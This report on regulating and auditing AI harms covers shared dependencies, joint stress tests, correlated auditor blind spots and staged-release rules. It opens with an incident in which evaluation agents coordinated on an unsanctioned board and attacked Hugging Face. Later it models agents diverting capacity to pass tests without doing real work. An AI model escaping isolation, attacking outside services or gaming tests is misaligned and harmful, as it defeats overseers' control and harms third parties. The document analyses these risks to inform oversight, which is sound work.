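In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found in their *Brief Independent Investigation* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Testing one agent alone could not have revealed this coordination. An auditor could in principle have monitored the whole group, because OpenAI ran all the agents. If agents from several companies had used the board, the auditor would have needed every company's records.

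Failures can also spread between AI systems and other infrastructure. Kolt and colleagues describe how a power outage can cause an internet outage that causes further power outages. An AI system that controlled the water supply for cooling data centres could similarly disrupt the AI systems running in them. Kolt and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk, though broad, largely leaves out such cascades.

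### Races in which shortcuts spread

Firms whose systems have no technical link can still cause harm together, if one firm's decision to skip precautions makes skipping them more attractive to its rivals. In the race modelled by Bova et al., a company gains 10 by skipping precautions when its rival takes them and 30 when its rival skips them too.

If a regulator imposes an expected fine of 20, two safe companies will stay safe, because skipping precautions would gain each of them 10 and cost 20. Two unsafe companies will stay unsafe under the same fine, because a company that changed alone would lose 30 and save only 20. An auditor therefore can't tell whether the fine will work without knowing what a company's rival is doing. To make the unsafe companies safe, the regulator has to raise the expected fine above 30 or get both to change at once. Once both are safe, any expected fine above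 10 keeps them safe.

Users of AI may also race. Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, presents a preliminary model in which people let AI do their reasoning and accumulate work that they couldn't check or redo themselves. This harms others in three ways:

- Heavy reliance on similar AI systems raises the chance that many users fail together.
- Society has fewer people who can detect AI's mistakes.
- Rising output puts pressure on everyone else to rely on AI more.

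In the model, years without a crisis make people feel safer while the true risk grows. If people first estimate the yearly risk at 5% and lower their estimate by a fifth after each quiet year, they will put it at 1.6% after five years. The model assumes that people learn this way, and someone who understood the underlying risk wouldn't make this mistake. It still gives auditors another reason to distrust a record without crises.

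### Why firms ignore their part in a common loss

Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, studies how such a loss affects investment. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models many firms that each hand computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent uses some of it for the firm's work and diverts the rest to an unauthorised task, such as passing a software test without writing software that works. If X is the total capacity that all the agents divert, the probability of a loss that hits everyone is

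q = 1 − e^(−ξX)

where ξ measures how sensitive the risk is to diversion. When the risk is small, doubling total diversion roughly doubles it.

Investors in the model account for the possible loss of income when they value firms, but they treat its probability as fixed because no firm is large enough to change it noticeably. Suppose the loss would cost 1,000 equal firms $500 billion in total, and one firm's diversion raises its probability by 1 in 100,000. That adds $5 million to the firms' total expected loss, but the firm responsible bears only $5,000. The two companies that shared a disaster in the earlier model of auditors' pay had some reason to be careful, but each of a thousand firms has almost none.

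Market prices discourage diversion to some extent. When agents everywhere divert more, useful AI work becomes scarce and wages fall, so the remaining useful work becomes more profitable. An agent that partly values its firm's profit then has a reason to divert less. The risk of a common loss encourages diversion, because it lowers the profit the firm expects to keep but doesn't affect the agent's score on the unauthorised task.

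In one of Pinter's examples, these forces balance when agents divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity. The 35% outcome is unstable, so identical firms with identical agents could end up at 3% or at 87%, depending on how much diversion the agents expect elsewhere. An auditor would not find the cause of this difference by examining one firm's agent in detail.

Firms in the model can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, to make diversion less rewarding. But more verification doesn't necessarily make people better off. When all firms verify more, they produce more and compete for the same workers, which raises wages. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which partly undoes the reduction in diversion. Verification also lowers the common risk, but this gain may not outweigh the effect on wages.

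Shifting a little spending from capacity to verification makes people better off. Suppose a firm has 100 units of capacity and its agent diverts 10, leaving 90 for useful work. The firm cuts its capacity to 98 and spends the savings on verification, which reduces diversion to 8, so it still has 90 units for useful work. If every firm does the same, total diversion falls by a fifth, and so does a small risk of a shared loss. No firm has enough reason to make this change alone, because most of the benefit goes to others.

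An audit requirement might therefore do more good if capacity also grew more slowly. For example, a law could require firms to spend a minimum share of their computing budget on verification. Pinter doesn't test such a rule, and the result for small shifts doesn't show how large a shift a regulator should require.

The size of the problem is also unknown. Pinter asked four language models for plausible values and collected 12 sets of answers. Their central estimates implied that agents would divert 1–7% of capacity and that the yearly chance of a common loss would be 0.1–1.3%. In two of the more pessimistic scenarios, that chance was about 68% and 83%. These figures are based on language models' guesses about AI, so they illustrate the theory but do not measure the risk.

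### Registers of shared dependencies

A regulator can start by finding out which components firms share. Each firm would list the AI model and version it uses, its cloud provider, its safety filters and the software that connects its agents to other systems. The regulator could then count how many firms would fail if a particular component failed.

EU law already does something similar in finance. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep registers of their technology suppliers. In November 2025 the EU's financial supervisors named 19 suppliers, including the largest cloud companies, as critical and therefore subject to direct oversight.

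A register of suppliers will miss similarities that nobody has disclosed. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models. To find such pairs, a regulator could give every model in use the same test cases. Testing 20 models takes 20 runs and allows 190 comparisons.

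*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a helpful measure for these comparisons, the number of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer divided by the number in which at least one is wrong. Suppose two models each err on 10% of cases, err together on 5%, and give the same wrong answer on 3%. At least one errs on 15%, so the measure is 20%. Kim and colleagues' measure would give 60%, because it leaves out the cases where only one model errs and the other could have caught the mistake.

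The comparison should also include some models that are not in use and, where possible, human experts. Otherwise, a blind spot that every tested model shares may look like a hard question, as Jo and colleagues found with OpenAI's models.

### Joint stress tests

Bank supervisors have more experience with shared risks, because many banks can hold the same kinds of loans. A stress test estimates each bank's losses in the same hypothetical crisis. In 2009 the US Federal Reserve tested the 19 largest bank holding companies and found that ten together needed about $75 billion more capital. It published the results, and the government promised to supply any capital the banks could not raise from investors. Most of the ten raised the money privately, and confidence in the banks improved.

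Early European tests were less successful. In July 2010 supervisors tested 91 banks and failed only seven. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but by November the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed in July 2011 and needed a state rescue that October. The tests did not properly account for the risk of governments defaulting on their debts. American tests had a similar gap in 2022, when the main scenario assumed very low interest rates. Silicon Valley Bank, which was not yet subject to the tests, failed the next year after rates had risen sharply.

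This record suggests that joint tests help when the scenario is severe enough and someone can make firms fix the problems. Supervisors also need to do their own calculations, since banks tend to understate their risk. Even then, a test that applies one scenario to each bank separately can miss the losses that a failing bank causes at others.

A joint test of AI systems should therefore include the connections between firms. Suppose each of the ten hospitals plans to switch to the same backup supplier if its software fails, and that supplier can take on only three hospitals at short notice. Each plan would pass if audited separately. An exercise in which all ten hospitals lost their software on the same day would show that seven had no backup.

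The regulator should also test a case in which the software keeps running but gives subtly wrong answers. Staff would notice an outage, but they may miss a mistake if they have stopped checking the software. Asking them to do a sample of the work without AI would show whether they can still do it.

### Comparing incidents across firms

Some shared faults can be detected only by combining reports from many firms. Suppose each of 100 firms normally has two serious AI errors a year, and a fault in a shared model adds an average of 0.5. A firm that has three errors instead of two will probably blame chance. Together, the firms would have about 250 errors instead of 200, and the chance of a rise that large without a new cause is below 1 in 1,000.

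Audits can find shared harm from firms' error reports only if the firms count errors in the same way and record which model version was involved. Somebody also has to combine the reports, since California's and New York's rules send them to different state offices. Hospitals and other users may see a fault before the developer does, so their reports also matter.

### Auditors that share a model with the firms they audit

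Auditors increasingly use AI to read records and test systems. If an auditor's AI uses the same model as the system it examines, the two may miss the same faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, calculate the effect. If the system and the auditor each miss a fault with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both miss it with probability

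p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each has a 20% chance of missing a fault, the chance that both miss it is 4% when their misses are independent, 12% when the correlation is 0.5, and 20% when it is 1, in which case the auditor catches no fault that the other misses.

Hiring more auditors doesn't solve the problem if they all use the same model. A group of n auditors provides as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.5, ten auditors are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of auditors is equivalent to more than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite research in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges, so using different families may not be enough.

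Kim and colleagues show how shared mistakes distort scores when one model judges another without an answer key. The judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions. If both models are right on 55% and make the same mistake on another 9%, the judge will score the model's accuracy at 64%. In the study, judges overrated models that were less accurate than they were, especially models from the same developer.

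Software that one model writes, defends and tests has the same weakness. In an experiment described in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), coding agents based on 23 models wrote 48 versions of one program, and the versions' failures overlapped substantially. People are not fully independent either. In an earlier experiment that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, 27 versions that programmers wrote separately failed together far more often than chance would predict. A shared model may also make it harder for victims to prove a failure in court, as Bauer (2026) assumes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*.

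Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, which components the auditor shares with the audited system, and whether the firm could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. An audit could therefore still get a 0 if a regulator appointed and paid the auditor but the auditor used the firm's own model. In one of their calculations, an internal team that relied on a second agent from the same model family and on the provider's logs found only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle have seen. The calculation uses assumed values, including that 90% of the second agent's misses were shared, so the figure is not an estimate for real audits.

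An auditor can also be a shared component. If one audit firm examined all ten hospitals with the same AI tool, any problem the tool couldn't detect would be missed at all ten. A regulator should therefore list in the register the AI models that auditors use, and have a person or an unrelated tool repeat the most important checks.

### Cost, confidentiality and whom to fine

Testing every combination of systems would be far too expensive, since a hundred firms form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Registers make the task manageable by showing which few components or connections could cause the largest losses. A joint exercise would cost $1 million if each of the ten hospitals paid $100,000. If a tenth of failures came from the shared component, the exercise would need to cut the $5 million expected loss by a fifth to pay for itself.

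Firms would also object to revealing their suppliers, incidents and weaknesses to competitors. A complete register would help attackers, and companies that met to discuss safety could use the meetings to coordinate prices. Firms should therefore report separately to the regulator, which would publish only combined results and protect the register like other sensitive security information. Incident reporting could follow the model of American aviation, where pilots can report safety problems to NASA instead of the regulator that could punish them, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing the reports.

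Deciding whom to fine is harder. When the cause is a faulty component from one supplier, the regulator can require that supplier to fix it, though the supplier may not be able to pay for all the harm. When the harm comes from several firms' choices, splitting the cost of the harm between them can leave each with too little reason to prevent it. In the earlier example, two firms cause $100 million of harm only if both skip a precaution. Suppose the precaution costs $60 million. If the firms split the cost of the harm, each pays $50 million and neither takes the precaution. If each has to pay the full $100 million, one of them will take it, which is the best outcome for society. The regulator may have to decide which one, since each would prefer to leave it to the other.

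Charging every firm for the full harm soon becomes unrealistic, since ten hospitals that failed together would each owe $5 billion. It would be more practical to give each firm duties that an auditor can check separately, such as keeping its register entry accurate, taking part in joint exercises and fixing the faults those exercises reveal. For example, the regulator could require seven of the ten hospitals to arrange a different backup and fine any that didn't, without waiting for a joint failure.

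## What should a regulator do when the harm is uncertain or of several types?

A single general-purpose model might recommend the wrong dose for a patient, slightly misinform millions of people, help someone plan a cyberattack, and fail at every company that depends on it. A regulator has to decide what to audit before anyone knows how large each harm will be, and the experts it might consult disagree.

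### What do experts expect?

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The study ran for three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

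The table gives the average chance of reaching the top level both if organisations carry on as they are and if they and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The second column is a rough match and isn't part of the study.

| Risk | Closest type of harm | Carrying on as now | With cost-effective efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Catastrophic | 21.5% | 12% |
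| False or misleading information | Diffuse | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Competitive races | Systemic | 16.6% | 7% |
| Inequality and unemployment | Systemic | More than 10% | 11% |

A regulator can't use these numbers to justify concentrating on one type of harm. Only 27% of the experts had the most common worry, weapons and cyberattacks, among their top three concerns. The study's top level also mixes types of harm, because a diffuse loss of about $12 for every person on Earth would reach $100 billion.

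The experts' percentages are probably too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to rate extreme outcomes as more likely than forecasters with a proven record do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Each expert rated only risks in their own field, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. The average stayed above 5% for all 24 risks even with cost-effective efforts, which suggests that some experts were reluctant to give very small numbers. The experts also disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcomes, the estimate that matters most for deciding whether to audit at all.

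### When the developer is more optimistic than society

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, look for a rule that works despite such disagreement. In their model, one developer sells an AI product to a population of N people over two periods. Each user causes a loss h to everyone, including non-users, so the total harm grows with the number of users. A developer that counts only its own loss releases the product if its value to a user, u, is above h. Release benefits society overall only if u is above (N + 1)h, which adds the loss to the N people in the population.

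At the start, nobody knows the size of the harm, h, and the developer thinks it is smaller than society does. Releasing the product to a limited number of people in the first period may reveal the harm to everyone.

Suppose a country has 10 million people, and a new AI news app is worth $50 a year to each of them. The app is either harmless or costs other people $200 a year for every user. Society thinks there is a 40% chance that it is harmful, so it expects $80 of harm per user. The developer thinks the chance is 15%, so it expects $30. The chance that a trial reveals whether the app is harmful is the square root of the share of the population in the trial, so a trial with a quarter of the population has a 50% chance. The two periods each last a year and count equally.

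| Rule | Users in the first year | Society's expected gain over two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million | −$600 million |
| Tax equal to the harm that occurs | 10 million | $0 |
| Tax equal to the harm society expects | 5 million | $62 million |
| Limited trial, then approval or withdrawal | 2.5 million | $75 million |

A tax on the harm that occurs would work if the developer shared society's view. But this developer expects to pay $30 per user in tax and earn $50, so it releases the app to everyone at once. The tax is still better than no rule because it makes the developer withdraw the app in the second year if the harm appears.

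Charging the expected $80 in advance stops the full release, because the developer would lose $30 on every user. The developer still wants a trial, because if the app proves harmless, the tax would fall to zero and it could sell the app to everyone next year. A trial that includes a share s of the population costs $30s per head of population. The information is worth $30√s per head to society, so the best trial would include a quarter of the population. The developer is 85% sure the app is harmless, so it values the information at $42.50√s per head and chooses a trial of about half the population.

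The regulator could correct for this if it knew what the developer believed. A tax of $92.50 would lead this developer to choose exactly 2.5 million users, but it would lead a developer that put the chance of harm at 35% to choose only 1.5 million. Asking developers what they believe doesn't help, because they could lower their tax by claiming to be pessimistic.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend a two-stage rule. The regulator first approves the product or limits it to a trial of a set size. After seeing the trial results, it allows a full release or orders a withdrawal. Every developer in the model wants to sell at least as many licences as the limit allows, so the regulator doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs. The rule also works when a developer can't pay for all the harm it causes, and when users ignore harm to themselves. More than 50 financial regulators already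 run similar trials, known as regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test new services on a limited number of customers.

The case against taxes applies only to a tax that charges the same amount for every user, which is the kind Guerreiro and colleagues compare with the two-stage rule. They note that a tax that rose sharply above the right number of users would work equally well, though such a tax would effectively limit the number of users.

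The model also evaluates every rule using society's beliefs, so it excludes the possibility that the regulator is too cautious. If the developer's 15% were the better estimate, the two-stage rule in the example would yield about $360 million less than an immediate release. The regulator therefore needs good evidence of its own, and independent audits of the trial are one way to get it. Without them, the developer would report the results that determine whether it can sell its product.

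### What if the release can't be undone?

The two-stage rule assumes that withdrawing the product ends its effects. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, shows how important this assumption is. In his model, society can discover harm only by using the technology, and the chance of discovering it equals the share of the population that uses it. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society can discover harm just by waiting.

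The next table uses the same $50 benefit and $200 harm as before. (It works from the model's payoffs, because the January 2024 draft has algebra slips in its printed thresholds.)

| Chance that the technology is harmful | Best first-year adoption if society can withdraw it | Best first-year adoption if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Everyone | Everyone |
| 20% | Everyone | Two-thirds |
| 30% | Everyone | Nobody |
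| 45% | Nobody | Nobody |

If the chance of harm is 30%, society expects to lose $10 per person in the first year, because the average harm of $60 exceeds the $50 benefit. If society can withdraw the technology, the 70% chance of a $50 gain in the second year makes up for this loss. If it can't, it could suffer the harm in both years.

Gans recommends full adoption or none when adoption is reversible, while Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a trial. They differ because they make different assumptions about how fast a small trial reveals harm. A trial on a quarter of the population has a 25% chance of finding the harm in Gans's model and a 50% chance in the example above. Neither paper measures this speed, and it must vary with the harm. A trial with a few thousand users might be enough to show that a chatbot gives wrong legal advice, but it would show little about whether the chatbot weakens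 a country's newspapers.

Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* reports Gans's view that misinformation, disruption to education and job losses are hard to assess until AI is in real use. This is plausible for diffuse and systemic harm. But the argument for fast adoption also depends on the harm being reversible, and the effects on education and jobs may not be.

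| Type of harm | Would a limited trial reveal it? | Would withdrawal end it? | Sensible first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Usually, if auditors follow up complaints | Usually, for future victims | A small release |
| Diffuse | Only with many users and a comparison group | Often, but slowly | A larger release to randomly chosen users or regions |
| Catastrophic | Rarely | No, if the disaster has happened or the model is freely available | Tests before anyone outside the company has access |
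| Systemic | Not if only one firm takes part | Not if firms have reorganised around AI | Adoption by one region or industry at a time |

The recommendations in the last column are inferences from the models. For catastrophic harm, suppose one person in 10 million would use an AI model to attempt a mass killing. A trial with 10,000 people has a 0.1% chance of including such a person, and if it did, the trial itself could cause the disaster. Guerreiro and colleagues count tests by hired experts as a form of trial, but their formulas assume that harm rises in proportion to the number of users, and here a single user could cause the disaster.

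A general-purpose model needs more than one of these stages. The developer would pass tests for catastrophic abilities before any release, then sell to a limited number of people while auditors looked for local and diffuse harm. Passing one stage wouldn't count as evidence for the next.

### When the developer learns in private

In the two-stage model, everyone sees the results of the trial. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) instead consider a developer that learns privately as its technology advances. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, how quickly, or whether it will learn anything. Progress is also irreversible in their model, because people who have learned to build a bomb don't forget how. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that gives the best result in the worst case.

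The proposed policy is a fixed fee for taking part, no further tax, and a hard limit on how far the developer can take the model. Suppose the next step in a model's development would earn the developer $10 billion if the technology is safe. If it isn't, the developer would lose $20 billion and society $200 billion. The developer will go ahead if it is more than 67% sure of safety, but society would want it to be more than 95% sure. A developer that is 80% sure will therefore continue when it shouldn't. The regulator can't tell it apart from one that is 97% sure, since both would claim 97%, so the limit stops both. Below the limit, the developer will still stop on its own if its tests go badly enough.

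If a regulator taxes each further step but sets no limit, its worst-case losses have no bound. When the danger is a rare disaster, each step without a disaster makes the developer a little more confident, perhaps just enough to keep paying the tax. As in Koh and Sanguanmoo's later paper on speed limits, a regulator that sets a limit can move it as it learns, but it should ignore the developer's assurances.

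The rule needs a measure of how far a technology has advanced. Koh and Sanguanmoo mention the number of calculations used to train an AI model, but a developer could improve its model in other ways and stay under the limit.

### When the evidence is noisy

An auditor tests only a sample of what a system does, so a bad system can pass by luck. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) examines when a regulator can still keep out every developer that breaks a rule and keep in every one that follows it. In the paper's model, a developer pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence that lets it earn more when its test results are better. Developers know their own systems, so the regulator wants those with bad systems to expect a loss and stay out.

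Singh and colleagues prove that this works only if any random mixture of systems that break the rule also breaks the rule. They also need a technical condition about borderline cases. Suppose a rule lets a system make errors for at most 12% of older people and at most 12% of younger people. System G errs for 20% of older people and no younger people, and system H does the reverse, so both break the rule. A developer that used each at random half the time would make errors for 10% of each group, which the rule allows.

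Suppose an honest developer has one system that errs for 10% of each group. Its test results match the mixture's exactly, so its expected earnings from any licence are the average of what G and H would earn. If the entry fee is $15 million and the honest developer expects to earn more than that, then at least one of G and H must too. The regulator therefore cannot admit the good system without also admitting a bad one.

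The regulator could instead limit the average error across the two groups, which avoids the problem. But a system that errs for 2% of older people and 16% of younger people would pass a limit of 10%. The regulator has to choose between a rule that developers can't game and one that protects each group.

In an experiment with bird photographs, Singh and colleagues compared an image classifier that relied on the background with one trained to rely on it less. The second classifier's licence grew to the maximum of 250, while the first never recovered its entry fee of 15. The approach suits harm that shows up often in tests. It assumes that developers respond rationally to expected profit. It also assumes that one developer's result doesn't depend on what others do, so it can't deal with systemic harm.

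### Do the usual triggers identify the right firms?

Regulators must decide whom to audit before they know how much harm each firm causes. Laws mostly use things that are easy to observe, such as computing power, revenue, sector or number of users, but each can be a poor measure of harm.

Regulators use the computing power spent on training as a proxy for catastrophic harm, which has the advantage that a developer knows the figure before release. But it is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, by outside estimates. That is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, yet V3 performed about as well as leading models that had probably used ten times as much.

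Revenue shows which firms can afford an audit. California's law on advanced AI reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But Clearview AI was far smaller than that when it collected billions of photographs from the internet without asking the people in them and sold face searches to the police. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. A revenue threshold also tends to exempt judgment-proof firms, which have too little money to pay for the harm they cause.

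Sector is a better guide to local harm, but only if the law classifies systems by what they do instead of by the industry that uses them. The experts in the Delphi study rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors, and put accommodation and food services near the bottom. In 2025, security researchers got into the system behind McDonald's hiring chatbot with the password "123456" and could have accessed up to 64 million job applicant records. A rule for recruitment software would have covered the chatbot, but a rule limited to high-risk industries would not.

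The number of users is a reasonable proxy for diffuse harm, which usually needs a large audience, but a poor one for catastrophic harm. Counting customers would not have flagged the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

None of the four thresholds identifies systemic harm. A small supplier with ten customers would fall below all of them, even if those customers were all the hospitals in one region.

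A regulator could use the thresholds to decide which firms file a short return, and then use the returns to decide which firms to audit. The return would list what each system does, which people other than customers it could hurt, and which outside models it depends on. If 2,000 firms had to file, returns at $2,000 each would cost $4 million in total, while auditing every firm at $150,000 each would cost $300 million. The regulator should also audit a few randomly chosen firms just below each threshold, because firms have a reason to stay below it.

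### One audit or several?

Much of the cost of an audit comes before any testing, when auditors read documents, arrange access and interview staff. Suppose this preparation costs $100,000 and testing for each type of harm costs another $50,000.

| Firm | Four separate audits | One audit of all four types | One audit of the relevant types |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose developer, revenue $10 billion | $600,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
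| Hiring-software start-up, revenue $2 million | $600,000 (30% of revenue) | $300,000 (15%) | $150,000 (7.5%) |

A combined audit halves the cost for both firms, but the start-up shouldn't have to pay for tests of whether its software can help build a weapon. Auditing only the relevant types of harm is much cheaper for small firms, which usually cause one or two. If the start-up builds on a larger company's model, it could also rely on that model's audit for anything it hasn't changed.

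For the large developer, the saving from a combined audit is small compared with the potential harm. Few auditors understand both hiring statistics and biological weapons. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a fault for each type of harm, each undetected fault costs outsiders $50 million, and a generalist finds 40% of faults where specialists find 60%. Using the generalist would then save the developer $300,000 but cost outsiders an extra $4 million on average. A lead auditor could arrange access once and bring in specialists, which would keep most of the saving.

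Separate audits can also produce conflicting orders. An auditor worried about cyberattacks might want a developer to keep users' conversations for a year, while an auditor worried about privacy wants it to delete them after 30 days. Someone other than the developer should weigh the two risks together, because the developer would probably follow whichever order was cheaper.

A regulator can combine the fieldwork for different harms and still issue a separate finding on each. Singh and colleagues warn that a regulator may be able to enforce each of several requirements alone but not all of them together. When failing any one test means failing overall, a mixture of systems with different faults can pass, as the mixture of G and H did. A single mark could also let a developer offset a poor result on discrimination with a good one on security. Separate findings, each with its own penalty, would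 prevent that. They may also reduce the mixing problem, although Singh and colleagues don't test this arrangement.
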